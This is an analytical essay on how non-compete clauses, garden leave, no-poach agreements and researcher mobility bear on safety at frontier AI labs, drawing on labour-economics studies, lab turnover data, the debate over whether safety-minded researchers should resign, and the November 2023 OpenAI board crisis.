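The pressure for a British ban comes partly from former DeepMind staff. In September 2026 Inherent Labs, an AI start-up founded by DeepMind alumni, published a letter in which 20 founders called for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and paid leave that keeps people out of work, according to a Ukrainian-language report by Syzov (2026). On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation. Crane (2026) observed in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* that Burnham gave no details of how it would work. Ingham (2026) reported in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* that finance and consulting lobby groups asked Burnham to reform the clauses rather than scrap them.

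The Budget then confirmed the plan, with details to follow early in 2027. Ward-Brennan (2026) reports in *Consultancies vulnerable as government plots non-compete axe* that ministers intend to focus on "workers", which would probably exclude partners who own a share of their firm. An AI researcher with stock units is an employee and should be covered, unless the law has a salary threshold. For now, DeepMind's existing non-compete clauses are as enforceable as they were before the announcement.

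### China's paid restrictions

China allows non-competes but requires the former employer to pay compensation every month they are in force. Its Labour Contract Law limits them to senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, for at most two years after they leave. If the contract doesn't specify an amount, courts generally award 30% of the person's average pay over the year before they left. Official guidance in September 2025 recommended at least 30% of previous pay, or at least 50% if the restriction lasts more than a year.

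Senior researchers are easier to restrain at Chinese labs than in California, but a company has to pay those it restrains, which gives it some reason to restrain only people whose knowledge is worth protecting. A lab that paid the minimum compensation to a researcher earning the equivalent of $500,000 a year would owe her $150,000 for a one-year restriction, which is small compared with what the labs pay to recruit people.

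### Other ways to keep people from moving

A lab that cannot use non-competes can instead lengthen the notice period and put departing workers on garden leave, when they are paid but do no work. Because they are still employees, they may not work for anyone else. Ward-Brennan (2026) argues in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that City lawyers had prepared such alternatives well before Burnham's speech. The government says it will also deal with lengthy notice periods. If it does not, DeepMind could replace a six-month non-compete with six months' garden leave and delay a researcher's move to a rival by just as long.

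For a researcher with a safety concern, garden leave can be worse than an ordinary non-compete. She immediately loses access to test results and colleagues, yet she still owes her employer loyalty and can't take another job, even outside AI. But she keeps her salary, which makes it easier to resign than an unpaid restriction would. In Florida, garden leave can last up to four years on full salary. Under the combined terms that Greenberg Traurig describes, each day of the notice period that she doesn't work shortens a later non-compete by a day.

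California's ban on non-competes does not stop companies from suing over trade secrets, meaning commercially valuable information that they take reasonable steps to keep secret. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential files before he took a job at OpenAI. A federal judge in California temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI, which had much the same effect on him as a non-compete.

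Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, some American courts block a person from starting a new job, even if she took no documents, on the theory that she could not help using what she knows. California courts reject the doctrine, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 forbids judges to block a job merely because of what a person knows. A researcher who leaves with no files is therefore fairly safe in California. She may still hesitate if a lawsuit would mean a year of stress and legal bills, and she has to be careful about taking evidence for a safety complaint with her.

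Even without non-competes, employers can restrain workers by agreeing not to recruit one another's staff. Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and other technology companies made such agreements between 2005 and 2009 in California, the state best known for banning non-competes. The US Department of Justice stopped the agreements in 2010, and these four companies later paid $415 million to settle a claim by their employees. In *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, Matthew Gibson compared salaries that workers posted on Glassdoor during and after the agreements, and found that each agreement lowered salaries at the companies involved by about 5%.

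No-poach agreements between companies threaten staff's bargaining power more directly than a single company's non-compete, because they don't appear in a researcher's contract, where she could see and challenge them. They are also usually illegal. Slaughter and May's *Labour markets in the spotlight* (2026) reports that a recent ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on Portuguese football clubs has drawn new attention to them from competition lawyers in Europe.

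### What happened where the law changed

The idea that non-compete law shapes a technology industry became prominent through Ronald Gilson's *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). Silicon Valley had overtaken the technology companies along Route 128, near Boston, and an influential explanation credited its more open business culture. Gilson pointed out that Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not. He argued that engineers in California carried know-how from one company to the next, so each company lost some secrets but the region as a whole benefited. No company would have given up its own non-competes while its competitors kept theirs, but the state's old statute made them unenforceable for every company. Gilson based the argument on legal history and a comparison of the two regions, and did not measure how often people moved.

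*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), by Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, used a monthly American household survey from 1994 to 2001 to measure how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers. Living in Silicon Valley raised the monthly rate by about 0.8 percentage points, roughly 40% of the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests that state law played a part. But Californians in other industries, to whom the same law applied, moved no more than people in other states. The economists attribute this to the special value of job-hopping in computing, where a good design at one company can quickly make another's obsolete. An unmeasured difference between computer companies in California and elsewhere could also produce the same pattern.

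A better test comes from Michigan, where the legislature replaced its old competition laws in 1985 and, apparently without noticing, repealed a 1905 ban on non-competes. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to track inventors' moves between employers before and after the change, and compared Michigan with other states that still did not enforce non-competes. Michigan inventors' mobility fell by 8.1% relative to that of inventors in the other states. The fall was 15.4% for those whose skills were specific to their company and 16.2% for those who specialised in a narrow technical field.

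Many AI researchers are narrow specialists too, so the larger figures may be more relevant for a lab. The method is harder to apply to AI labs, because it detects a move only when an inventor files patents at both companies, and it misses people who leave research altogether. The data also come from a state that the car industry dominated, although Marx and colleagues controlled for changes in that industry.

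Hawaii changed its law in the opposite direction in 2015, when it banned non-competes for technology workers only. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) found that mobility among those workers rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. It also found, using employment records from 30 states, that technology workers who started a job in a state with average enforcement held 8% fewer jobs over eight years and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers who started in a state with no enforcement. Hawaii's technology industry is small and far from other technology hubs, so a ban could have a larger effect where many competitors are within driving distance.

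*The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025) reports similar effects, using changes in enforcement across American states over more than two decades. Stricter enforcement lowered workers' mobility and earnings, and it also lowered earnings just across the border in other states. It kept workers from using a tight labour market to win higher pay. AI researchers have been in an extremely tight labour market, so they may have more to lose from strict enforcement than the average worker in the study.

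The effects on companies are more mixed. Jessica Jeffers, in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2024), combined employment histories from LinkedIn with court rulings and statutes that changed how strictly states enforced non-competes. Stricter enforcement reduced departures, especially from knowledge-intensive jobs, and fewer companies started in the sectors that rely on those jobs. But established companies that relied on such workers raised their investment in equipment by roughly a third. A company that expects to keep its engineers has more reason to buy the machines they use, and AI labs spend far more on machines than most companies.

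*A Review of the Economic Evidence on Noncompete Agreements* reports a similar division across the literature. Most studies associate stricter enforcement with lower wages and mobility, but also with more investment in training and capital. The effect on new companies is less settled. *Joint Submission of trade secret lawyers* (2021), addressed to regulators, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study that questions whether enforcing non-competes reduces the number of start-ups. The lawyers have an interest in the answer, since their clients often want these clauses, but the bank's study deserves weight of its own because it used the same change of law in Michigan.

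### Clauses that deter without a court

A ban on non-competes does not free workers to leave if they think their contract still binds them. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) reports a 2014 survey of about 11,500 American workers. People with non-competes were less likely to leave their jobs, and those who left were more likely to go to a company that did not compete with their old one. This held even in states where no court would enforce the clause.

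The survey also helps to show why. Workers with non-competes looked for jobs about as much as workers without them and received about as many offers from competitors. But those with non-competes often gave the clause as an important reason for turning such offers down, especially if they thought their employer would sue. Companies don't assign non-competes at random, so workers who sign them may differ in other ways, but the workers' own explanations are some evidence that the clauses matter.

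Telling people about the law helps only partly. In a later experiment, Prescott and Starr told workers whether their non-competes were enforceable. This changed many workers' beliefs, but some still counted an unenforceable clause as a reason not to take a new job. The letters that California required in 2024 should therefore have reduced the problem but not ended it. Researchers at the large labs can afford lawyers and hear constantly from recruiters, so they are probably less likely than most workers to misunderstand their legal position. A junior researcher on a work visa, or one who has moved from London to San Francisco with an old contract, may be less sure.

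### Whether freer movement leads to safer conduct

Economists have studied non-competes mainly for their effects on pay, job moves, start-ups and patents. There is very little direct evidence on how non-competes affect whistleblowing or workplace safety, and none from AI labs. A few studies from finance and accounting are more relevant, but their findings differ on whether mobility improves conduct.

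Clifford and Gerken, in *Property Rights to Client Relationships and Financial Advisor Incentives* (2021), studied American brokerage firms that agreed to let departing financial advisers take their clients' contact details to a new employer. Advisers could then move more easily. Clients also complained about them less, probably because advisers took better care of clients they could take with them. AI researchers have no similar stake in the people an unsafe model might harm, most of whom are strangers to them.

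Mobility can also help people escape the consequences of misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about half of American financial advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and that 44% of that group found work in the industry again within a year. A competitor might likewise hire someone an AI lab had dismissed for bypassing safety tests, particularly if the competitor never learned the reason.

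Fear of losing staff may even make managers behave worse. Gao, Zhang and Zhang (2018) found that companies became less likely to inflate their earnings after state courts adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which makes it harder for employees to join a competitor. One explanation is that executives had been exaggerating their company's success to keep employees who could easily leave. An AI lab is similarly tempted to rush out an impressive model if it fears losing researchers to whichever company seems to be winning.

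The studies of Michigan and Hawaii provide stronger evidence about mobility than about safety. If 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers leave in an ordinary year, an 11% increase in mobility means 11 more departures, spread over the year and made for many different reasons. The earlier example required 50 people to resign at once over a single decision. A change in the law could still matter more in a crisis than in an ordinary year, because it would make it easier for staff to carry out a threat to leave, even if they never did. But staff would also have to know about the decision, agree that it was unsafe, and convince managers that enough of them would go.

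Comparing the labs as they are now cannot show whether non-compete law affects safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all based in California, which bans non-competes, yet their safety rules differ widely. DeepMind differs from all three in much more than its London contracts. A British ban that covered high earners would be more informative, because it would free DeepMind's researchers in London while changing nothing for their colleagues in California. Economists could then compare how many people left each office. It would be much harder to tell whether the ban had changed a decision about safety, since both offices work on the same models.

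## Where departing researchers go and how that affects safety

When a researcher resigns over an unsafe release, her next job can matter as much for safety as the resignation. She may help a rival lab catch up, or she can join an organisation that tests models and help outsiders understand the risks. Wherever she goes, her old lab has one fewer person to object to the next release.

A lab loses less when a researcher leaves AI altogether than when she joins a rival, because none of her knowledge reaches a competitor. Managers can therefore ignore her departure more easily.

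### How many researchers leave each lab

The labs do not publish staff turnover, so outsiders estimate it from online profiles and other public records. The largest recent sample, from the data company Zeki, covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It uses information compiled in August 2026 and excludes managers, executives and interns. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports how many people each lab hired for every one who left. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire instead measured retention, which *#2 AI Labs* defines as the share of employees hired at least two years earlier who were still at the company at the end of their second year.

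| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | no figure |

The hires-per-departure ratio makes fast-growing labs look better at keeping people than they are. If two labs of 1,000 people each lose 100 in a year, but one hires 200 and the other 1,000, their ratios are 2 and 10 even though both lost the same share of staff. DeepMind's ratio therefore fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to 2 partly because its hiring slowed. SignalFire's measure avoids this problem. Its figures imply that Anthropic lost about 11% of these employees a year and OpenAI about 18%, but the employees counted had all joined by 2023, before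 the bidding for researchers became extreme.

Both sources show Anthropic gaining staff from its rivals. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio for DeepMind was nearly eleven to one. In Zeki's data, Anthropic was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind.

Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves between seven frontier labs up to late August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, mostly in June and July 2025, and in 2026 more people went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Software compiled the list, and the press rarely covers ordinary engineers, so it is better evidence of where well-known researchers went than of how many people moved.

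Reliable figures for xAI are scarce. According to TensorFeed, a little-known AI news site, none of its 11 co-founders remained by April 2026.

### Money, computing power and other reasons to move

Meta's recruiting in the summer of 2025 raised what leading researchers could expect to earn, with packages reportedly reaching hundreds of millions of dollars and sometimes billions. One target was Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up for which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had just raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that co-founder Andrew Tulloch had turned down a Meta offer worth up to $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta late in the year.

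Three more members of the founding team returned to OpenAI in January 2026. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff, who thought money was the main reason for the departures. The researcher said staff had also been frustrated by the lack of a clear product plan, though the startup had apparently since dealt with this. Limited computing power may have contributed too, because young labs struggle to get enough chips for their research. By the summer a fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, had left, citing her health and a wish for a more focused job. Axios reported that she then rejoined OpenAI to work on AI that improves its successors.

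Pay and access to chips are hard to separate as reasons for moving, since the companies that can pay the most usually also have the most chips. Still, high pay seems better at attracting researchers than at keeping them. Several of Meta's most expensive recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI. Some researchers told Axios that they expect AI to automate more of their work, which gives them a reason to take a large offer now.

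Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the departures were driven by cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft and the appeal of getting OpenAI and Anthropic shares before a listing, but also by low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Zeki's researchers add that DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules, including a six-month embargo on some papers. This fits Stern's finding that scientists will accept lower pay for the freedom to publish.

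Almost none of these accounts mention concern about safety. Journalists mostly cover star researchers moving between rich companies, so they may miss quieter departures, but it would be a mistake to treat most moves as protests. When researchers leave for better offers, managers learn nothing about whether the last release was too risky.

### When know-how reaches a rival

A researcher cannot legally take a lab's code with her, but she remembers which experiments failed, and that knowledge can save her next employer months of work. Information can also leak before anyone changes jobs. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

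Faster spread of know-how may weaken safety by leaving a leading lab less time for careful testing. Suppose a lab is two months ahead of its nearest rival and plans a month of tests before a release. If a former researcher saves the rival six weeks, the lead shrinks to about two weeks, and finishing the tests would put the lab behind. Decker (2026) argues more generally in *Three Points About AI Safety* that companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions. An AI company sponsored the post, although Decker says this did not influence his views.

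Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models this worry formally. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on precautions. Adding teams can raise the danger. Giving teams better information about one another's capabilities can also raise it, because a team that knows it is in a close race has more reason to take risks. Staff who move between labs carry this sort of information. But the model assumes an enormous prize for finishing first, and nobody has checked its predictions against what labs did after particular researchers moved.

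A lead also helps only if the leader uses it for safety work. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique by a pseudonymous writer, describes Anthropic's plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended). The writer expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, there is little lead for departures to erode, and the plan was fragile even without them.

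Safety practices can spread the same way. A researcher who has built a good test for dangerous capabilities can build another at her next lab, and she may refuse to work without one. The size of this benefit is uncertain. Labs often publish their safety methods but keep their training methods secret, so a lab that hires from a competitor probably learns more about making models stronger than about making them safe.

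Labs may also improve their safety records to attract researchers. Anthropic's success at hiring from OpenAI and DeepMind would be encouraging evidence of this if safety were the main attraction. However, Fortune links that success at least partly to the autonomy Anthropic gives its staff, and the company's shares were also rising in value.

### New labs founded by worried researchers

In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was scaling up its technology without sufficient safeguards. Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible developer ever since, as PBS noted in September 2026. But their departure also added a competitor to the AI race, and Anthropic has become one of the strongest in the industry.

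Whether this made AI safer depends on what would have happened otherwise. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help shape the character of its models, discusses the question in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, and feels worse when he imagines the industry without it. But he is less sure than he would like to be, and warns that the comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more cautious, or lost every argument and helped it move faster.

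One likely benefit is that Anthropic set an example. It published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. CA23 criticises Anthropic's strategy but says the company probably did improve some of its competitors' safety practices. The order of publication alone doesn't prove Anthropic's influence, because governments were pressing all the labs for similar commitments at the time. Competition has also changed Anthropic, which cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason for dropping its implied commitment to pause.

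A new lab adds less to the race if it does not sell models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion for Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said the company might release nothing until it found a fundamentally safer technique. It had not released a model by January 2026. By then Meta had hired away Daniel Gross, one of its co-founders, which suggests that a safety mission does not protect a small lab from losing people to a richer one. Most start-ups by former lab researchers don't have such a mission. David Silver, for example, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round.

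### Evaluators, governments and leaving AI

In late August 2026 Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that politicians will not agree to restrain AI while only the companies can see what their newest models can do, and that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He wants companies to report incidents and near misses and submit to independent assessments, and he hopes to show that outside checks can work.

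When researchers leave a lab for an outside evaluator or a government, they bring expertise to people who can question the lab without its permission. Former safety team members know which tests a company tends to run and where a reassuring result might be misleading. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, had worked at OpenAI. Governments have also recruited from the labs. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining Britain's AI Security Institute, and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at its American counterpart in 2024.

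How much former lab researchers can help an evaluator depends on the access the company gives. They may know exactly what to ask for, but the company can usually refuse, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of the evidence in METR's October assessment. Their inside knowledge also goes out of date quickly, so evaluators need to recruit from the labs again every year or so, though they can't compete with the labs' pay.

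Other researchers leave the field entirely. Jacob Coxon did so in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 to study poetry, Future Humanism reported. Their knowledge does not help rival labs catch up, but evaluators cannot use it either. They may influence public debate, but they will find it harder to judge new models once they stop working on AI.

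### Who remains at the lab

If the most worried researchers leave first, their resignations can make it harder for the remaining staff to restrain the lab. Suppose 90 researchers at the lab in the earlier example would join a pledge to resign, and 60 signatures are enough to stop an unsafe release. If 31 of the 90 leave one by one over two years, and the lab replaces them with people who see less danger, the pledge can no longer reach 60 signatures, even if the lab has not changed anyone's mind.

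Many employees who worry about safety still work at the labs. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow down automated AI development. In November Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Parekh (2026) relays in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable models.

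Worried researchers are not necessarily ready to object, however. The July statement asked governments to act but did not ask any company to stop, so signing it carried little risk. Coxon described an atmosphere "almost of resignation" among former colleagues, who accept that the race will happen and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible. People who think this way may sign letters for years without threatening to leave.

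Hiring may affect the balance of opinion at a fast-growing lab more than departures do. At Zeki's figure of 152% annual growth, a research staff of 1,000 becomes 2,520 in a year, and at least 60% of them are new. If many of the recruits come for the safety mission, the lab can lose dozens of critics and still have more than before. If they come mainly for the shares, as Dario Amodei reportedly fears, the critics could become a small minority even if none of them leaves. Nobody outside the labs has data on new recruits' views.

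### Whether safety-minded researchers should leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped to create modern AI, called on lab researchers who put safety first to resign. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects each company's belief that it must win the race because only it will use the technology morally. He also does not expect sufficient regulation in time.

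Bengio also writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the research he loved, and he asks lab staff to consider whether they are doing the same. He acknowledges that they have far more information and resources than the public. As an alternative, he offers LawZero, his non-profit in Montreal, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He is recruiting for his own organisation, but unlike most calls to resign, his gives researchers somewhere to continue technical work.

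Carlsmith wrote the fullest defence of working at a lab by someone who works at one, eleven months before Bengio's appeal. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He took the job anyway because labs can do some useful things that outsiders can't do as well, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and sharing credible evidence of danger. Some of this work could make governments more willing to slow AI down, so he doubts that people who want restraint should always work outside the companies.

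Carlsmith does not think his decision to join Anthropic depends on whether the company does good overall. To a first approximation, someone who joins a harmful institution strengthens whatever it already does, but a particular job can have the opposite effect. He admits that colleagues and equity may distort his judgement, and that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's safety talent. He is also wary of any plan that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business, and those are the decisions a worried employee would most want to influence.

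Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, relies more on replaceability. Halberstadt argues that plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or DeepMind, so if a worried researcher turns down an alignment job, someone equally skilled who doesn't care about catastrophic risk will take it. The paper therefore recommends joining, announcing in advance which decisions would make one resign, and coordinating with colleagues if the company makes one of those decisions.

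The two halves of this advice are in some tension. If a lab can immediately replace a researcher with someone just as good, it loses little when she leaves, so a threat to resign has to work through publicity or through many people leaving together. If she is hard to replace, her threat is stronger, but quitting would also slow the lab down. Bengio's appeal has the opposite difficulty, because when an irreplaceable safety researcher leaves, the lab loses her safety work and may release the model anyway.

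Whether a researcher should leave therefore depends largely on her job. If she makes models more capable, she mainly speeds up the lab, so the case for leaving is stronger the harder she is to replace. If she tests models for dangerous behaviour, being hard to replace is a reason to stay, provided that managers act on her results. Anthropic's 22 hires for every departure suggest that it can fill most posts, though the ratio doesn't show how good or how cautious the new people are.

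The debate grew sharper in November, after the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for the view that worried companies should stop and worried employees should quit, whatever their competitors do. Alexander supports a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen. Without one, he argues, survival may depend on having careful people at the leading companies, and mass resignations would remove them.

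In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that a pause may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm clearly help win support for a pause, and that reasonable versions of the strategy probably help even if no pause follows. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objects to the idea that the good companies should build dangerous AI first. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it to openly nationalist arguments for American dominance, because both assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate. Alexander replies, in a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that he prefers a mutual pause among governments or, failing that, a pause among the more careful companies.

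Insiders' influence is harder to judge, partly because the people who know most about it have reasons to overestimate it. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that funding, status and career prospects draw safety researchers towards cooperation with the labs. He says junior researchers hesitate to criticise companies they may want to join. His examples include the field's largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving, which once paid for a seat on OpenAI's board and whose chief executive later left for Anthropic. These incentives make the number of people who choose to work from the inside poor evidence that the approach works, though they do not show that it fails.

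Some proposals would let a lab slow down without its researchers having to leave. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving suggests that a company stop its work on more capable models and move the staff to alignment and products, then resume training if its rivals do not pause as well. The researchers' knowledge would therefore not go to a competitor. Irving doubts that companies would readily promise to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' behaviour. Some researchers who wanted to build stronger models might also leave for a lab that had not paused.

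## What happened when staff used their leverage

The argument for staying at a lab depends on managers giving way when enough researchers object. Staff at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested this several times since 2018, with letters, resignations and, in one case, a threat by almost the whole company to leave. Staff won more with that threat, made at OpenAI in November 2023, than with any other protest, but they were not asking for more caution. Staff did ask for caution in later campaigns, but it is much harder to tell what those achieved.

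### Google's Project Maven

Google helped the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. In spring 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned over the project, but the signatories did not threaten to resign together. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

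The signatories made up less than 5% of Google's workforce, but the company had little to lose by agreeing to their demand. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, while Google's annual revenue exceeded $100 billion. In the resignation model, G was so small that losing a few AI specialists could outweigh it. The result favoured caution about military uses, though not about the safety of the models. It did not last, as Palantir later took on Maven work and Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025.

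A similar letter achieved less in early 2026. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, then resigned, though she expressed deep respect for Altman and his team, according to Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI*. Altman acknowledged that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI kept it but tightened its wording on surveillance.

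### How OpenAI's staff reversed the board's decision

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Its only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening.

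Some of the directors' reasons emerged only much later. Sutskever had sent the three outside directors secret memos about Altman that autumn. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an Atlantic article adapted from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that he told them he did not trust Altman to control artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most things people can). More than 90 current and former employees gave interviews for the book. The directors had also found that Altman had kept things from them, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new releases.

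Three senior researchers, Szymon Sidor, Aleksander Madry and research director Jakub Pachocki, resigned within a day of the dismissal, according to The Verge Today's *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023). Madry ran the team that evaluated AI risks, so at least one of the staff responsible for safety did not side with the board.

Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. On Monday staff published a letter saying they would soon join the two men at Microsoft unless every director resigned and the board reinstated both. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. One of them was Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

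The board gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. The staff got only part of what they had demanded. D'Angelo stayed as a director, neither Altman nor Brockman got a board seat at first, and the new board commissioned an outside investigation.

### Why the board believed the threat

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had publicly promised OpenAI's staff jobs that matched their current pay, so they could leave without the usual financial loss. One Microsoft estimate, disclosed in Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, put the cost of hiring them at about $25 billion, an average of more than $30 million each.

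The staff could also have continued much the same work at Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology. California bans non-competes, so OpenAI could not use one to keep them. The letter worked much like the conditional pledge described earlier, except that everyone could see who had signed.

The threat may still have been partly a bluff. One employee told Business Insider a few weeks later that nobody had wanted to work at Microsoft, which they considered big and slow. Nobody is known to have signed a contract there, and Microsoft might have struggled to get its shareholders to pay for hundreds of packages worth tens of millions of dollars. But the directors could find out only by refusing, and if the threat was real, they would be left running an almost empty company. Investors were also pressing the board to bring Altman back.

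Even then, the threat worked only because most of the directors wanted OpenAI to survive. Sutskever confirmed in sworn testimony in October 2025, given for Musk's lawsuit, that executives had told the board the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. He said Toner replied that letting this happen would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Her position was not absurd, because the non-profit's stated duty was to humanity rather than to investors or staff. A board whose members all agreed with her could have ignored the letter, at least if they also believed that Microsoft would do no more harm than OpenAI with the same people.

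### Why almost everyone signed

Money was an obvious reason. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy equity from staff in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. An employee whose stake had been worth $1 million at the earlier price could now expect it to be worth about $3 million, and could sell some of it within months. If the company collapsed, the sale would presumably be cancelled and her equity might become worthless. Another employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. On a podcast in May 2024, Toner also named the coming sale as one of several reasons people did not want OpenAI to collapse.

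Many staff were also loyal to Altman, to Brockman and to one another. Hundreds of them posted heart symbols or the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Posting was easy, but the first three researchers to resign did so before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Although they could easily have found other work, they were risking their equity with no promise that anyone would replace it. Money alone explains their resignations less well than it explains why staff signed the letter on Monday.

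Others feared that OpenAI would collapse. In Toner's account, staff heard that the only options were Altman's immediate return with a new board of his choosing or the destruction of the company. She thought other outcomes were possible. Sutskever's reversal is the best evidence that the fear was real. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, so loyalty to Altman can hardly explain why he signed. He had a financial stake in OpenAI, but he also had it when he voted to dismiss Altman.

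The board's conduct gave people another reason to sign. In the letter, employees accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI. Throughout the weekend, the directors gave no example of what Altman had supposedly concealed. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and the board was inexperienced. Much of his evidence had come from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and he had not checked it with others involved. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

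Some people may have signed because refusing felt risky. Toner said staff were afraid to go against Altman. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems, did not sign. According to *OpenAI #8*, a post on Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI's interviewers asked Aschenbrenner about his activity during the board crisis and his team's loyalty to the company before it dismissed him in 2024.

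More than nine in ten staff signed the letter, so the list of signatures cannot show which motive mattered most. It would have included both researchers with $10 million in equity and recent recruits with almost none. Most people probably had several of these motives at once. The tender offer gave staff a strong reason to want Altman back quickly, and the board's silence left anyone with doubts about him with nothing to weigh against that. If the directors had published their evidence on the first day, far fewer people might have signed, though perhaps still enough to force the directors out.

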